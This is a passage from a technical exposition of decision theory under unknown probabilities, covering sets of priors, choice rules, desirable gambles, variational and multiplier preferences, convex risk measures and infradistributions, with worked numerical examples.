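Only one closed convex set fits a given worst-case functional, but other sets can give every gamble the same lowest expected value. Suppose there are two states, a and b, and p(a) is either 0.1 or 0.9. A gamble that pays x in a and y in b has expected value y + p(a)(x − y). This is linear in p(a), so its lowest value on the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 is at one of the two ends. The two-point set and the whole interval therefore define the same functional I.

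The interval is the *convex hull* of the two points, which consists of the points and all their mixtures. A set of distributions and its convex hull always give the same lowest expected values, as *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) notes. Adding a set's limit points does not change these values either. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues let p(a) be anything above 0.4, up to 0.75. A bet that pays 1 if a occurs is better than a sure 0.4 under every distribution in this set, but both have a worst-case value of 0.4. A functional therefore fixes only the closed convex hull of a set.

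### A choice among three options

Whether the missing information matters depends on how a person uses the set to choose. Suppose they can have 1 if a, 1 if b, or 0.6 for sure. Consider three rules:

- Maxmin picks the option with the highest worst-case value.
- *Maximality*, the rule usually paired with Walley's lower previsions, rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set.
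- *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, keeps every option that is optimal under at least one distribution in the set.

| Rule | p(a) is 0.1 or 0.9 | p(a) is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Sure 0.6 | Sure 0.6 |
| Maximality | All three options | All three options |
| E-admissibility | The two bets | All three options |

When p(a) is 0.5, each bet is worth 0.5, so the sure 0.6 is best. When p(a) is 0.1 or 0.9, one of the bets is worth 0.9. E-admissibility therefore rejects the sure 0.6 for the two-point set but not for the interval, which includes 0.5. Maximality keeps it in both cases, because neither bet is worth more than 0.6 at both 0.1 and 0.9.

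Schervish and colleagues compare the three rules on a similar choice, with a sure payoff of 0.4 and p(a) anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Maxmin picks the sure 0.4, because each bet could be worth as little as 0.25. But for every value of p(a), at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more. Maxmin can thus select an option that is not optimal under any distribution in the set, even when the set is convex. People disagree about whether that is a fault or the point of being cautious. The usual argument from sure losses doesn't settle it, because Schervish and colleagues prove that under all three rules, no finite collection of gambles that a person would strictly choose over not betting can lose in every state.

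They also show that E-admissibility can distinguish convex sets that differ by a single boundary point. In their example, two convex sets of distributions over three states differ only in whether they contain (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The options are a sure 0.2, a gamble paying (1, 0, 0) and a gamble paying (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). All three have expected value 0.2 under that distribution, and the last is not optimal under any other distribution in either set. E-admissibility therefore permits the last gamble only for the set that contains the distribution, while maximality treats the two sets alike.

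### Bewley's rule: dropping completeness

Maxmin keeps completeness and weakens independence. The economist Truman Bewley did the opposite in a 1986 paper, published as Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. Under his rule, f is preferred to g only if f has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. This is essentially the comparison used in the theory of buying prices, but Bewley derives it from axioms on preferences. For gambles on finitely many states, the main ones are:

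- A gamble that pays at least as much as another in every state, and more in some state, is preferred.
- Preference is transitive, and no gamble is preferred to itself.
- If f is preferred to g, so is any gamble close enough to f.
- Independence holds without restriction.

Two further axioms cover conditional preferences and events with known probabilities. Together, the axioms imply that a closed convex set of distributions represents the preferences. Every distribution in the set gives every state a positive probability, because a higher payoff in any one state is always an improvement.

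Independence holds because mixing f and g with the same third gamble shrinks the difference in their expected values by the same factor under every distribution. The sign of the difference stays the same, so if f had the higher expected value under every distribution, its mixture does too. Completeness fails when f has the higher expected value under one distribution and g has it under another. This leaves the bets on red and black in Ellsberg's urn unranked. Raiffa's objection that Ellsberg's choices violate independence doesn't apply, because it depends on strict preferences that someone who ranks gambles this way doesn't have.

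An incomplete ranking does not determine a choice when neither option is better. Bewley adds an *inertia* assumption, that a person gives up the status quo only for something they prefer. This explains why people who disagree often don't bet with each other. If one person gives an event a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 and another between 0.5 and 0.8, no odds are favourable to both under all their distributions. Two people with exact probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65 would both bet at odds corresponding to 0.55.

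Inertia also answers the objection that someone with incomplete preferences can be led into a sure loss. Suppose p(a) lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and a person holds the bet on a. They swap it for the bet on b, which is neither better nor worse, and then swap that for the bet on a minus a fee of 0.05. Neither swap goes against a preference, but they end up with their original bet and 0.05 less. With inertia they refuse both swaps, because they trade only for something they prefer. Since preference is transitive, a series of such trades can never leave them with a worse version of what they started with. Bewley concedes that inertia doesn't follow from rationality and argues only that the two are consistent.

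### Completing the ranking

People often have to choose between options that their evidence does not rank. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) therefore gives the same person two rankings. A preference is *objectively* rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively* rational if others cannot convince them that it is wrong. The objective ranking may be incomplete, but the subjective one is complete because it describes what the person will choose.

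Both rankings are transitive, monotone and continuous. The objective ranking satisfies full independence and is complete for constant acts, while the subjective ranking satisfies only certainty independence. They differ on independence because the standard argument for it extends an argument that f is at least as good as g to their mixtures with h, but a subjective preference may have no such argument behind it. Someone who knows nothing about two states may treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good only because of the symmetry. They can reasonably prefer an even mixture of the two, a perfect hedge, to either one alone, although independence would require indifference.

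Two axioms connect the objective and subjective rankings. *Consistency* requires that if a gamble f is objectively at least as good as a gamble g, then f is also subjectively at least as good as g. *Caution* requires that if f is not objectively at least as good as a constant c, then c is subjectively at least as good as f.

Together, these axioms give every gamble its worst-case value. For example, the bet on a, with p(a) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, is objectively at least as good as a sure 0.1, so by Consistency its subjective value is at least 0.1. It is not objectively at least as good as any constant above 0.1, so by Caution its subjective value is at most 0.1. The same argument applies to every gamble. The objective ranking is therefore Bewley's, the subjective ranking is maxmin, and both use the same set. Uncertainty aversion follows from Caution, so it is not a separate assumption.

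The maxmin rule uses the whole set mainly because of Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. If we replace Caution with uncertainty aversion, the subjective ranking is still maxmin, but possibly over a smaller set. If the subjective ranking satisfies full independence, the smaller set is a single distribution from the original set. Cerreia-Vioglio (2011), in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, weakens Caution so that the person can treat some distributions in the set as more plausible than others. The maxmin rule is thus one way to complete Bewley's ranking, so a person can accept the ranking without accepting the rule.

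*Variational Bewley Preferences* (Faro 2014) relaxes the unanimity requirement. Under its rule, f can be ranked at least as high as g even if f is worse under some distribution p, provided that the expected loss is no more than a tolerance assigned to p. Small losses can add up, so transitivity may fail. Suppose the tolerance for p is 0.15 and, under p, f is worse than g by 0.1 and g is worse than h by 0.1. Then f can be ranked at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, but f cannot be ranked at least as high as h because the loss is 0.2. Adding either transitivity or independence to Faro's axioms brings back Bewley's rule.

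Dropping completeness still does not recover the shape of the set. If f is at least as good as g when p(a) = 0.1 and when p(a) = 0.9, it is at least as good for every value in between. Gilboa and colleagues state the general result that such comparisons also determine only the set's closed convex hull.

### Desirable gambles

Under independence, whether f is preferred to g depends only on the difference f − g. We can therefore describe a person's preferences by the gambles they strictly prefer to the zero gamble, called *desirable* gambles. A set of desirable gambles obeys the four coherence rules given earlier for accepted gambles.

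Such a set can contain information that prices lack, especially about events of probability zero. Suppose there are three states, and two people both give a probability 1. Each finds any gamble with a positive payoff in a desirable, and any with a negative payoff in a undesirable. They differ only on gambles that pay 0 in a:

- The first person finds such a gamble desirable if f(b) + f(c) > 0.
- The second finds it desirable if 0.9f(b) + 0.1f(c) > 0.

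Both people would pay up to f(a) for any gamble f, so their ordinary prices agree. But for a bet on b that is cancelled if a happens, the first would pay up to 0.5 and the second up to 0.9. The functional I(f) = f(a) determines neither number. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) explains that the usual way to condition a lower prevision on an event of lower probability zero gives only the lowest payoff in that event, here 0. This rule loses information in ordinary statistical models. In a bivariate normal distribution, each exact value of one variable has probability zero, but learning that value gives an informative normal distribution for the other.

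A set of desirable gambles can also break ties between gambles with the same price. Two people may agree on the price of every gamble on a fair coin, including conditional prices, while only one of them finds it desirable to lose 1 on heads and win 1 on tails. But desirability concerns one gamble at a time, so it cannot distinguish the two-point set from the interval.

### Choice functions

A *choice function* records which options a person keeps from each finite menu. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published axioms for such functions in 2010. In *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018), De Bock and de Cooman interpret choice functions in terms of desirable gambles. A person who rejects an option is saying that at least one other option on the menu is strictly better, but not necessarily which one.

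In the earlier example with the two-point set, rejecting the sure 0.6 means that exchanging it for at least one of the two bets is desirable. Exchanging it for the bet on a gives (0.4, −0.6), and exchanging it for the bet on b gives (−0.6, 0.4). The first exchange has expected value 0.3 when p(a) = 0.9, and the second does when p(a) = 0.1, but neither has positive expected value in both cases. A set of desirable gambles cannot include both exchanges, because they add up to a sure loss of 0.2. It can include one or neither, but it cannot express that at least one is desirable without specifying which.

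De Bock and de Cooman therefore start from finite sets of gambles that contain at least one desirable gamble. Their axioms extend the rules for single gambles. For example, such a set still contains a desirable gamble after we add gambles to it or remove 0 from it. If two sets each contain a desirable gamble, and we form a positive combination of every pair with one gamble from each set, at least one of these combinations must be desirable. They prove that every choice function that satisfies the axioms can be represented by a family of ordinary sets of desirable gambles. A person rejects an option exactly when every set in the family contains the gamble of exchanging that option for some alternative, which may differ from set to set.

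De Bock and de Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, add further axioms to obtain simpler representations. An Archimedean axiom, which excludes preferences too weak to show up in prices, reduces each set of desirable gambles to a lower prevision. A mixing axiom then reduces each lower prevision to a single probability distribution. Together, the two axioms give E-admissibility over a set of distributions, and this set need not be convex.

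The mixing axiom says that if a person rejects an option when mixtures of the other options are on the menu, they should still reject it when those mixtures are removed. Maximality violates this axiom. Suppose p(a) is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and the menu contains a sure 0.4 and the bets on a and b. Maximality keeps the sure 0.4, but rejects it if we add a fair coin toss between the two bets, which is worth 0.5 in either state. E-admissibility rejects the sure 0.4 from both menus.

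*Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) drops two of these axioms: the Archimedean axiom, because that axiom rules out the preferences that desirable gambles can represent, and a convexity axiom, because the latter is hard to reconcile with maximality. Therefore, no single theory can both keep the information about events of probability zero and reduce everything to ordinary probability distributions.

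### Independence as a test of convexity

The clearest reason to want a non-convex set is the judgement that two events are independent. The set of all distributions under which two given propositions are irrelevant to each other is not convex. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) credits this example, the simplest, to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Seidenfeld turned this into a test of decision rules. De Bock and de Cooman (2021) illustrate the test in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* with a patient in Brussels and the weather at the South Pole. If the patient's condition is independent of that weather, a doctor should not pay to learn the weather and then use it to choose the treatment.

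Suppose the first treatment is worth 1 if the patient has a condition and 0 otherwise, and the second is worth 0 if the patient has it and 1 otherwise. The condition and a polar storm can each have any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and they are independent under every distribution in the set. The weather plan gives the first treatment if there is a storm and the second if there is not.

| Distribution | First treatment | Second treatment | Weather plan, before its cost |
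|---|---|---|---|
| Both events have probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Both events have probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Even mixture of these two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

If the two events are independent, the weather plan is worth a weighted average of the two treatments, so it is never worth more than the better one. The plan is therefore not E-admissible at any positive price for the weather report. But the events are not independent under the even mixture, which gives them a joint probability of 0.41, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.25. If the set is replaced with its convex hull, E-admissibility allows the doctor to pay up to 0.32 for the report.

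De Bock and de Cooman prove that E-admissibility passes Seidenfeld's test exactly when the events are independent under every distribution in the set. The requirement is much stricter for maximality with a single lower prevision, which passes only if the condition has an exact probability, unless the storm is practically certain to happen or not to happen. They suggest this could be an argument for E-admissibility.

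But someone who values hedging has a reason to reject the test. Each treatment has a worst-case value of 0.1, while the weather plan has a worst-case value of 0.18, because the weather works like a coin toss between the treatments. Maxmin therefore assigns the report a value of 0.08, even though the doctor considers the weather irrelevant to the patient's health. The test assumes that such randomisation is worthless, but under uncertainty aversion it can have value.

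The case for non-convex sets also depends on what the set represents. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) notes that if the set only summarises a person's betting behaviour, requiring independence under every distribution is excessive, because that requirement treats a set and its convex hull as different. If the set is a list of candidates for the true distribution, the requirement is reasonable. Even then, a person who is unsure which candidate is true may bet according to a mixture. If they think a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, they should bet as if the chance were 0.5, although they are certain it is not.

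Mixing is harmless there because only one event is involved. In the medical example, the even mixture links the chance of a storm to the chance of the condition, which contradicts the doctor's judgement that they are unrelated. To keep that judgement, the doctor can let each probability range over a full interval but must exclude mixtures that link them. The resulting set is not convex but has the same worst-case values as its convex hull, so the functional I cannot record the judgement.

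## Without positive homogeneity: penalties in place of a set

Positive homogeneity makes a hundred units of a bet worth exactly a hundred times one unit. Someone might stake a little on an unfamiliar coin but want much better terms before staking a lot. No worst-case expectation over a set of probabilities describes this person, because such an expectation gives a bet the same value per unit at every stake.

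If we drop positive homogeneity, a penalty takes the place of the set. A *penalty* c assigns to every probability distribution p a number c(p) ≥ 0, which may be infinite. Maccheroni and colleagues proved that a functional I is normalised, monotone, constant additive and concave exactly when

I(f) = min over p of [E_p(f) + c(p)]

for some penalty whose lowest value is 0. Every distribution is now a candidate for the worst case, but one with a high penalty matters only for gambles that do very badly under it. Preferences of this form are called *variational*.

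In terms of preferences, dropping positive homogeneity means replacing certainty independence with weak certainty independence. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) motivates this by noting that a mixture that is almost entirely a constant act has almost no ambiguity. A person may dislike the ambiguity of an act f but not mind the little that remains in such a mixture, yet certainty independence requires the same ranking in both cases. Weak certainty independence does not require the ranking of acts to stay the same when they are mixed with a constant act.

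Assumptions about time lead to the same functionals. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) studies people who value a plan recursively, one period at a time, and shows that their preferences must be variational if they are also monotone and uncertainty averse. Constant additivity follows from these assumptions and does not have to be assumed separately.

### Deriving the penalty

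The penalty can be calculated from the values of I:

c(p) = sup over f of [I(f) − E_p(f)].

No smaller penalty would work, because the representation requires E_p(f) + c(p) ≥ I(f) for every gamble f. It remains to show that for each f, some distribution gives equality. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) does this with a single separation theorem. If gambles can have any bounded payoffs, the argument is as follows.

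1. Fix f. Since I is concave, its graph has a tangent plane at f that it never rises above. So there is a linear function T with I(g) ≤ I(f) + T(g − f) for every gamble g.
2. Let g = f + e, where e is never negative. By monotonicity I(g) ≥ I(f), so T(e) ≥ 0.
3. Let g = f + 1 and then g = f − 1. By constant additivity, T(1) ≥ 1 and T(−1) ≥ −1, so T(1) = 1. T is therefore the expected value under some distribution r.
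4. Step 1 now says that I(g) − E_r(g) ≤ I(f) − E_r(f) for every g. The supremum that defines c(r) is therefore reached at f, which gives I(f) = E_r(f) + c(r).

Applying this to f = 0 shows that the lowest value of c is I(0) = 0. The penalty is also convex and lower semicontinuous (it never jumps upward at a limit point), because it is a supremum of continuous linear functions of p. It is the only penalty with these two properties that represents I, although, as with sets, others that lack them may also represent I.

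If I is positively homogeneous, the penalty reduces to a set. In that case

I(af) − E_p(af) = a[I(f) − E_p(f)]

for every a ≥ 0. If the difference on the right is positive for even one gamble, scaling the gamble up makes it as large as we like, so c(p) is infinite. If it is never positive, c(p) is 0. The penalty takes only these two values, and the distributions with penalty 0 form the set C. For the functional W on Ellsberg's urn, the penalty is 0 when p(red) = 1/3 and infinite otherwise.

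### Relative entropy

In 2001, the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the best-known penalty to model people who have a best guess q about the probabilities but do not fully trust it. The penalty is θR(p‖q), where θ is a positive number and R is the *relative entropy*, the sum over states of p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)). R is 0 when p = q and grows as p moves away from q. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets θ as the degree of trust in q. If θ is infinite, the person maximizes expected utility under q.

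These *multiplier preferences* are popular in macroeconomics because the minimum has a closed form:

I(f) = −θ ln E_q[exp(−f/θ)].

To see why, write Z for E_q[exp(−f/θ)], and let r be the distribution with r(s) = q(s) exp(−f(s)/θ)/Z. This shifts probability from q towards the states where f pays little. Substituting r into the definition of relative entropy gives

E_p(f) + θR(p‖q) = −θ ln Z + θR(p‖r).

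The last term is never negative and is 0 only when p = r, so the minimum is −θ ln Z.

Suppose θ = 1, the best guess is a fair coin, and a bet pays k on heads and nothing on tails.

| Stake k | Value of the bet | Value per unit staked | Chance of heads that gives the minimum | Penalty at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.488 | 0.475 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.269 | 0.111 |
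| 10 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.00005 | 0.693 |

When the stake is small, the person values the bet at almost its expected value under the best guess. At a stake of 10, they value it almost as if the coin never landed heads. However large the stake, the bet is never worth more than ln 2, about 0.693, because that is the penalty for a coin that always lands tails.

The value of θ depends on the utility scale. If we double every utility, we must double θ to describe the same preferences, so "θ = 1" means nothing until we fix the unit of utility.

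If we know the utility scale, we can infer θ from one choice, but not whether the person has multiplier preferences. For example, if a person values a bet on either colour from Ellsberg's urn B at 0.4, this fits both a set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 and an entropy penalty with a best guess of 1/2 and θ of about 1.22. If the prize doubles in utility, the bet's value is 0.8 under the set but about 0.63 under the entropy penalty, so we need a second choice at a different stake to distinguish the two.

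Other penalties behave differently at high stakes. Suppose the penalty is θ times half the expected squared deviation of p(s)/q(s) from 1. When the stakes are small, the value of a gamble is then its mean minus its variance divided by 2θ. With θ = 1, a bet of 1 on the coin is worth 0.375, close to its value under relative entropy. At a stake of 10, the mean-variance formula gives −7.5, even though the bet cannot lose. The penalty functional is monotone, so it departs from the formula at this stake and gives 0.5.

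### Small stakes and large stakes

If we multiply a gamble f by a positive number t, its value per unit is

I(tf)/t = min over p of [E_p(f) + c(p)/t].

Raising the stakes therefore has the same effect as shrinking the penalty. As t approaches 0, any positive penalty grows without bound per unit, and the value per unit approaches the lowest expected value over the distributions with c(p) = 0. As t grows, any finite penalty per unit shrinks to 0, and the value per unit approaches the lowest expected value over the distributions where c(p) is finite. Every functional of this kind therefore approaches a worst-case rule at each extreme, with a smaller set of distributions for small stakes and a larger set for large ones.

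For the entropy penalty on a coin, the smaller set contains only the fair coin and the larger contains every coin, so the value per unit falls from 1/2 towards 0 as the stake grows. A less extreme penalty might be 0 when the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the distance from that range when the chance is elsewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and infinite otherwise. A bet of k on heads is then worth 0.4k up to k = 1 and 0.2k + 0.2 after that. Its value per unit is 0.4 for stakes up to 1 and then falls towards 0.2, with 0.3 at a stake of 2 and 0.22 at a stake of 10.

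A drawback of this flexibility is that scaling up both options by the same factor can reverse a person's preference. With the entropy penalty and θ = 1, the person prefers a bet of 1 on the fair coin to a sure 0.3, but prefers a sure 3 to a bet of 10. To describe their caution with a set of distributions, we would need a different set for each stake.

Superadditivity also fails. Ten bets of 1 on the same toss are worth 0.380 each when valued separately, a total of 3.80, but only 0.693 together. A person who buys them one at a time, ignoring those they already hold, can pay several times what the whole collection is worth to them. Assuming superadditivity as well as concavity would prevent this, but it would also bring back positive homogeneity. Concavity and I(0) = 0 give I(2f) ≤ 2I(f), and superadditivity gives I(2f) ≥ 2I(f), so I(2f) = 2I(f). The same argument works for other multiples.

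The inequality I(2f) ≤ 2I(f) also means that caution never decreases as the stakes rise. However, Fabbri and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost half the subjects became more tolerant of ambiguity as its relative size increased.

### Models that are only approximations

Someone who uses a set of probabilities assumes, in effect, that the truth is somewhere in the set. A penalty can relax that assumption. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) start with a set Q of models that a person has scientific reasons to consider, and suppose the person fears that none of them is exactly right. The penalty on a distribution p is the distance from p to the nearest model in Q, so it is 0 for the models in Q and positive for all other distributions.

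With relative entropy as the distance, we can take the two minima in either order, so the person can compute the multiplier value under each model in Q and then take the lowest. Suppose Q contains the coins with a chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6, and θ = 1. A bet of 1 on heads has its lowest value, 0.291, under the coin with a chance of 0.4, whereas plain maxmin over Q gives 0.4. At a stake of 0.1 the value per unit is 0.388, so the fear of misspecification hardly matters for small bets. If θ is infinite, the fear disappears and the rule is maxmin over Q.

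This separates not knowing which model is right from suspecting that all of them are wrong, two sources of caution that maxmin combines. But the separation depends on knowing Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat Q as part of the person's information and give the person two rankings, as in the account of objective and subjective rationality. In the first, one gamble is safely better than another if its penalized value is at least as high under every model in Q. The second compares gambles by the lowest of these values and is a cautious completion of the first.

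If two people have variational preferences with the same unbounded utility, the one with the lower penalty is more averse to uncertainty. When c₁(p) ≤ c₂(p) for every p, the person with penalty c₁ chooses a sure payoff over a gamble whenever the person with c₂ does, and the converse also holds. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) applies the same axioms to statistics, using a ranking of loss functions to derive a unique penalty on distributions of the data.

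### Why relative entropy?

Strzalecki proved that a variational preference has the relative entropy penalty θR(p‖q), with θ possibly infinite, exactly when it satisfies three of Savage's conditions. Maccheroni and colleagues had doubted that any meaningful axiom would single out this penalty. The first condition is the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts have the same outcomes on some event, changing those shared outcomes does not affect which act is better. The second is that a person's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. The third is that the states can be divided into events small enough to make no difference to a strict preference.

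None of these conditions involves entropy. Roughly, the sure-thing principle lets us treat the states separately, so that for some increasing function φ, the average E_q[φ(f)] ranks the gambles. Constant additivity requires this ranking to stay the same when every payoff rises by the same amount, so φ must be linear or exponential. Uncertainty aversion then leaves φ(x) = x, which gives expected utility, and φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), which gives the multiplier formula.

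The result implies that no entropy penalty on the three colours can reproduce Ellsberg's choices, because those choices violate the sure-thing principle. The red and black bets both pay nothing on yellow. If both instead pay 1 on yellow, they become the red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow bets, so the principle says that someone who prefers red to black must also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow. For example, if q gives each colour probability 1/3 and θ = 1, the red and black bets are both worth 0.237, and the other two are both worth 0.547.

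The choices reappear if we take the states to be the possible compositions of the urn. The red bet then gives a 1/3 chance of the prize in every state, so its value is 1/3. Suppose θ = 1 and q gives equal weight to an urn with no black balls and an urn with no yellow balls.

| Bet | Chance of the prize with no black balls | Chance of the prize with no yellow balls | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
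| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 0.279 |
| Red-or-yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 0.612 |
| Black-or-yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

Multiplier preferences thus describe Ellsberg's behaviour only if we separate the known odds from the unknown ones when we set up the states. Strzalecki makes the related point that, when acts pay money and involve no lotteries, a person with multiplier preferences, utility x and θ = 1 makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer with utility −exp(−x). These choices could therefore reflect either distrust of a model or ordinary risk aversion. Bets with known odds distinguish the two people, because only the first prefers betting on a coin known to be fair to betting on an unfamiliar one that they guess to be fair.

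### When utility is bounded

So far we have assumed that gambles can have arbitrarily large payoffs. If utility is bounded, they cannot, and choices do not fully determine the penalty.

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a person follows maxmin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. One penalty that represents this ranking is 0 on that range and infinite outside it. The formula for c(p) gives a different penalty, because it takes its supremum only over gambles with payoffs between 0 and 1. This penalty is the distance from p(heads) to the range, so it is 0.4 for a coin that never lands heads. It is finite everywhere but still gives every available gamble its maxmin value, because moving the chance of heads outside the range lowers the expected value by at most the distance moved, which is the penalty.

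Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that every variational preference has a smallest penalty c\* and a largest penalty d\*, and that a convex, lower semicontinuous function c represents the preference exactly when c\* ≤ c ≤ d\* at every distribution. In the example, c\* is the distance and d\* is the penalty that takes only the values 0 and infinity. The penalty in the earlier example, which became infinite below 0.2 and above 0.8, lies between them. That person grew more cautious as the stake rose, but only for stakes above 1, which bounded utility rules out.

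We can tell whether a ranking is maxmin by checking scale invariance, meaning that I(af) = aI(f) for the available gambles, with 0 inside the utility range. Equivalently, we can check whether the preference satisfies certainty independence. Checking whether a penalty that represents the ranking is finite is not enough, because when utility is bounded, the penalty c\* given by Maccheroni and colleagues' formula is finite everywhere for every ranking. This is because I(f) − E_p(f) cannot exceed the length of the utility range.

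We can use c\* to compare how averse people are to uncertainty, and d\* to find the smallest closed convex set of distributions to which we can restrict the minimum. This set, C\*, consists of the distributions where d\* is finite, together with their limit points. We call f *unambiguously* at least as good as g if it remains at least as good when we mix both with any third gamble in any proportion. This relation is Bewley's rule with the set C\*.

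For the maxmin person, C\* is the original range from 0.4 to 0.6. For the person with an entropy penalty, whose best guess is a fair coin and whose θ is 1, C\* is the range from 0.269 to 0.731 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Chances outside this range do not affect the value this person gives to any available bet, so we cannot infer from their choices how they would penalize such chances.

If utility is unbounded in at least one direction, c\* and d\* coincide and the penalty is unique. One direction is enough because, as Ball's proof shows, adding a constant to f does not change I(f) − E_p(f). We can therefore shift any gamble up or down until its payoffs fit within the utility range, so the supremum again covers every gamble.

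### Risk measures, prices and infradistributions

Finance has the same functionals under the name *convex risk measures*. With the sign reversed, the capital that a position f requires is

ρ(f) = max over p of [E_p(−f) − c(p)].

A position is acceptable without extra capital if its expected loss under each distribution p is at most c(p). The penalty c(p) is the loss that a regulator tolerates in a stress scenario. If the tolerance in a severe scenario is 1, a position that loses 0.5 in that scenario passes, but three times the position loses 1.5 and fails. A coherent risk measure has tolerance 0 in every scenario that counts, so scaling a position up or down doesn't change whether it is acceptable. Pelessoni and Vicig point out in *Convex Imprecise Previsions* that size can matter in practice, because someone who has to sell a large holding quickly may get less for it than the current price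 times the quantity.

Pelessoni and Vicig derive these functionals from buying prices. Walley's coherence test puts no limit on the amounts a person buys and sells. The person can therefore buy many units of a gamble and sell one gamble that pays the same total, so the price of the total must be at least the sum of the unit prices. A *convex* prevision only has to pass the test when the amounts bought add up to the amount of the one gamble sold. That restriction removes the requirement on prices, so a convex prevision need not be positively homogeneous.

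A convex prevision can assign a positive price to a gamble that always pays 0. Pelessoni and Vicig therefore require this price to be 0 and call the resulting functionals *centered* convex previsions. These are the penalty functionals, and they avoid sure loss even without positive homogeneity.

Their example of pooling expert opinions shows what the sign of the penalty means. Taking the lowest of several experts' estimates gives a coherent lower prevision. A penalty adds a margin to the estimate of an expert the assessor distrusts, so that this expert determines the minimum only when their estimate is far enough below the others. A nervous assessor might instead subtract the margin, but this gives the distrusted expert more influence. If the assessor subtracts a margin from every estimate, even a sure payoff of 0 gets a negative value, and the result is convex but not centered.

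The weaker condition also helps repair inconsistent prices. The earlier prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 for the three colours lead to a sure loss, so Walley's natural extension of them is infinite. The corresponding extension for convex previsions is finite, and its value for the zero gamble is 1/30. Subtracting 1/30 from each price gives about 0.267, 0.367 and 0.367, which add to 1.

In infra-Bayesianism, these functionals are the constant-additive infradistributions, apart from the continuity conditions needed when there are infinitely many states. An infradistribution can be written as a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b ≥ 0 is a constant. The value of f is the lowest value of m(f) + b over the set, where m(f) is the integral of f under m. If the infradistribution is constant additive, then in every pair whose b cannot be lowered without leaving the set, m is a probability distribution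 and b is the penalty on it. The infradistribution is crisp if all these penalties are 0.

Constant additivity matters when an agent chains functionals over time, from today's state to tomorrow's. A gamble that depends only on today's state is a constant once that state is known. If tomorrow's functionals map each constant to itself, the chain gives the gamble the same value as today's functional alone. This does not require positive homogeneity, so an agent can use penalties that are neither 0 nor infinite and still value today's gambles independently of its model of tomorrow.

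## Without constant additivity: caution that depends on the baseline payoff

Under constant additivity, a person's caution about unknown odds doesn't depend on how well off they are. Suppose someone assigns a value of 0.3 to a bet that pays 1 or 0 with unknown odds. If the bet comes with a sure payment of 5, constant additivity requires a value of 5.3. But someone who minds ambiguity less when the worst outcome is better might value it at 5.45. Neither a set of probabilities nor a penalty can describe this person, because both give constant additive functionals.

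### A measure and a bonus

If we drop constant additivity as well as positive homogeneity, and keep normalisation, monotonicity and concavity, we get infradistributions in general. They have the form

I(f) = min over (m, b) in H of [m(f) + b],

where H is a set of pairs, m is a measure and b ≥ 0 is a bonus that does not depend on the gamble. The *mass* λ of m is the total weight it gives to the states. If λ is positive, m is λ times a probability distribution p, so m(f) + b = λE_p(f) + b.

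As in Ball's proof for penalties, a tangent plane to I at a gamble f gives a measure m. Constant additivity forced the mass of m to be 1 in that proof, but without it the mass λ can differ from 1. Setting b = I(f) − m(f) gives I(g) ≤ m(g) + b for every g, with equality at f. Taking g = 0 gives b ≥ 0, and taking g = 1 gives λ + b ≥ 1.

Let H be the set of all pairs (m, b) for which m(g) + b is at least I(g) for all g. A pair in H is *minimal* if lowering its b would take it out of H. Each property below restricts the minimal pairs. The examples have two states, with payoffs x and y.

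| Kind of infradistribution | Condition, for all a ≥ 0 and all constants c | Minimal pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | λ + b ≥ 1 | min(x, 0.8y + 0.3) |
| Homogeneous | I(af) = aI(f) | b = 0 | min(x, 2y) |
| Cohomogeneous | I(1 − a + af) = 1 − a + aI(f) | λ + b = 1 | min(x, 0.5y + 0.5) |
| Constant additive | I(f + c) = I(f) + c | λ = 1 | min(x, y + 0.2) |
| Crisp | I(c + af) = c + aI(f) | λ = 1 and b = 0 | min(x, y) |

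Homogeneity removes the bonus because applying I(g) ≤ m(g) + b to the gamble ng and dividing by n gives I(g) ≤ m(g) + b/n, so taking n large lowers b to 0. Cohomogeneity is the same property measured from 1 instead of 0, so if every payoff moves twice as far from 1, the value does too. The same argument then lowers λ + b to 1. Under constant additivity, every constant c satisfies c ≤ λc + b. This fails for large positive c if the mass λ is below 1 and for large negative c if it is above 1, so λ must be 1.

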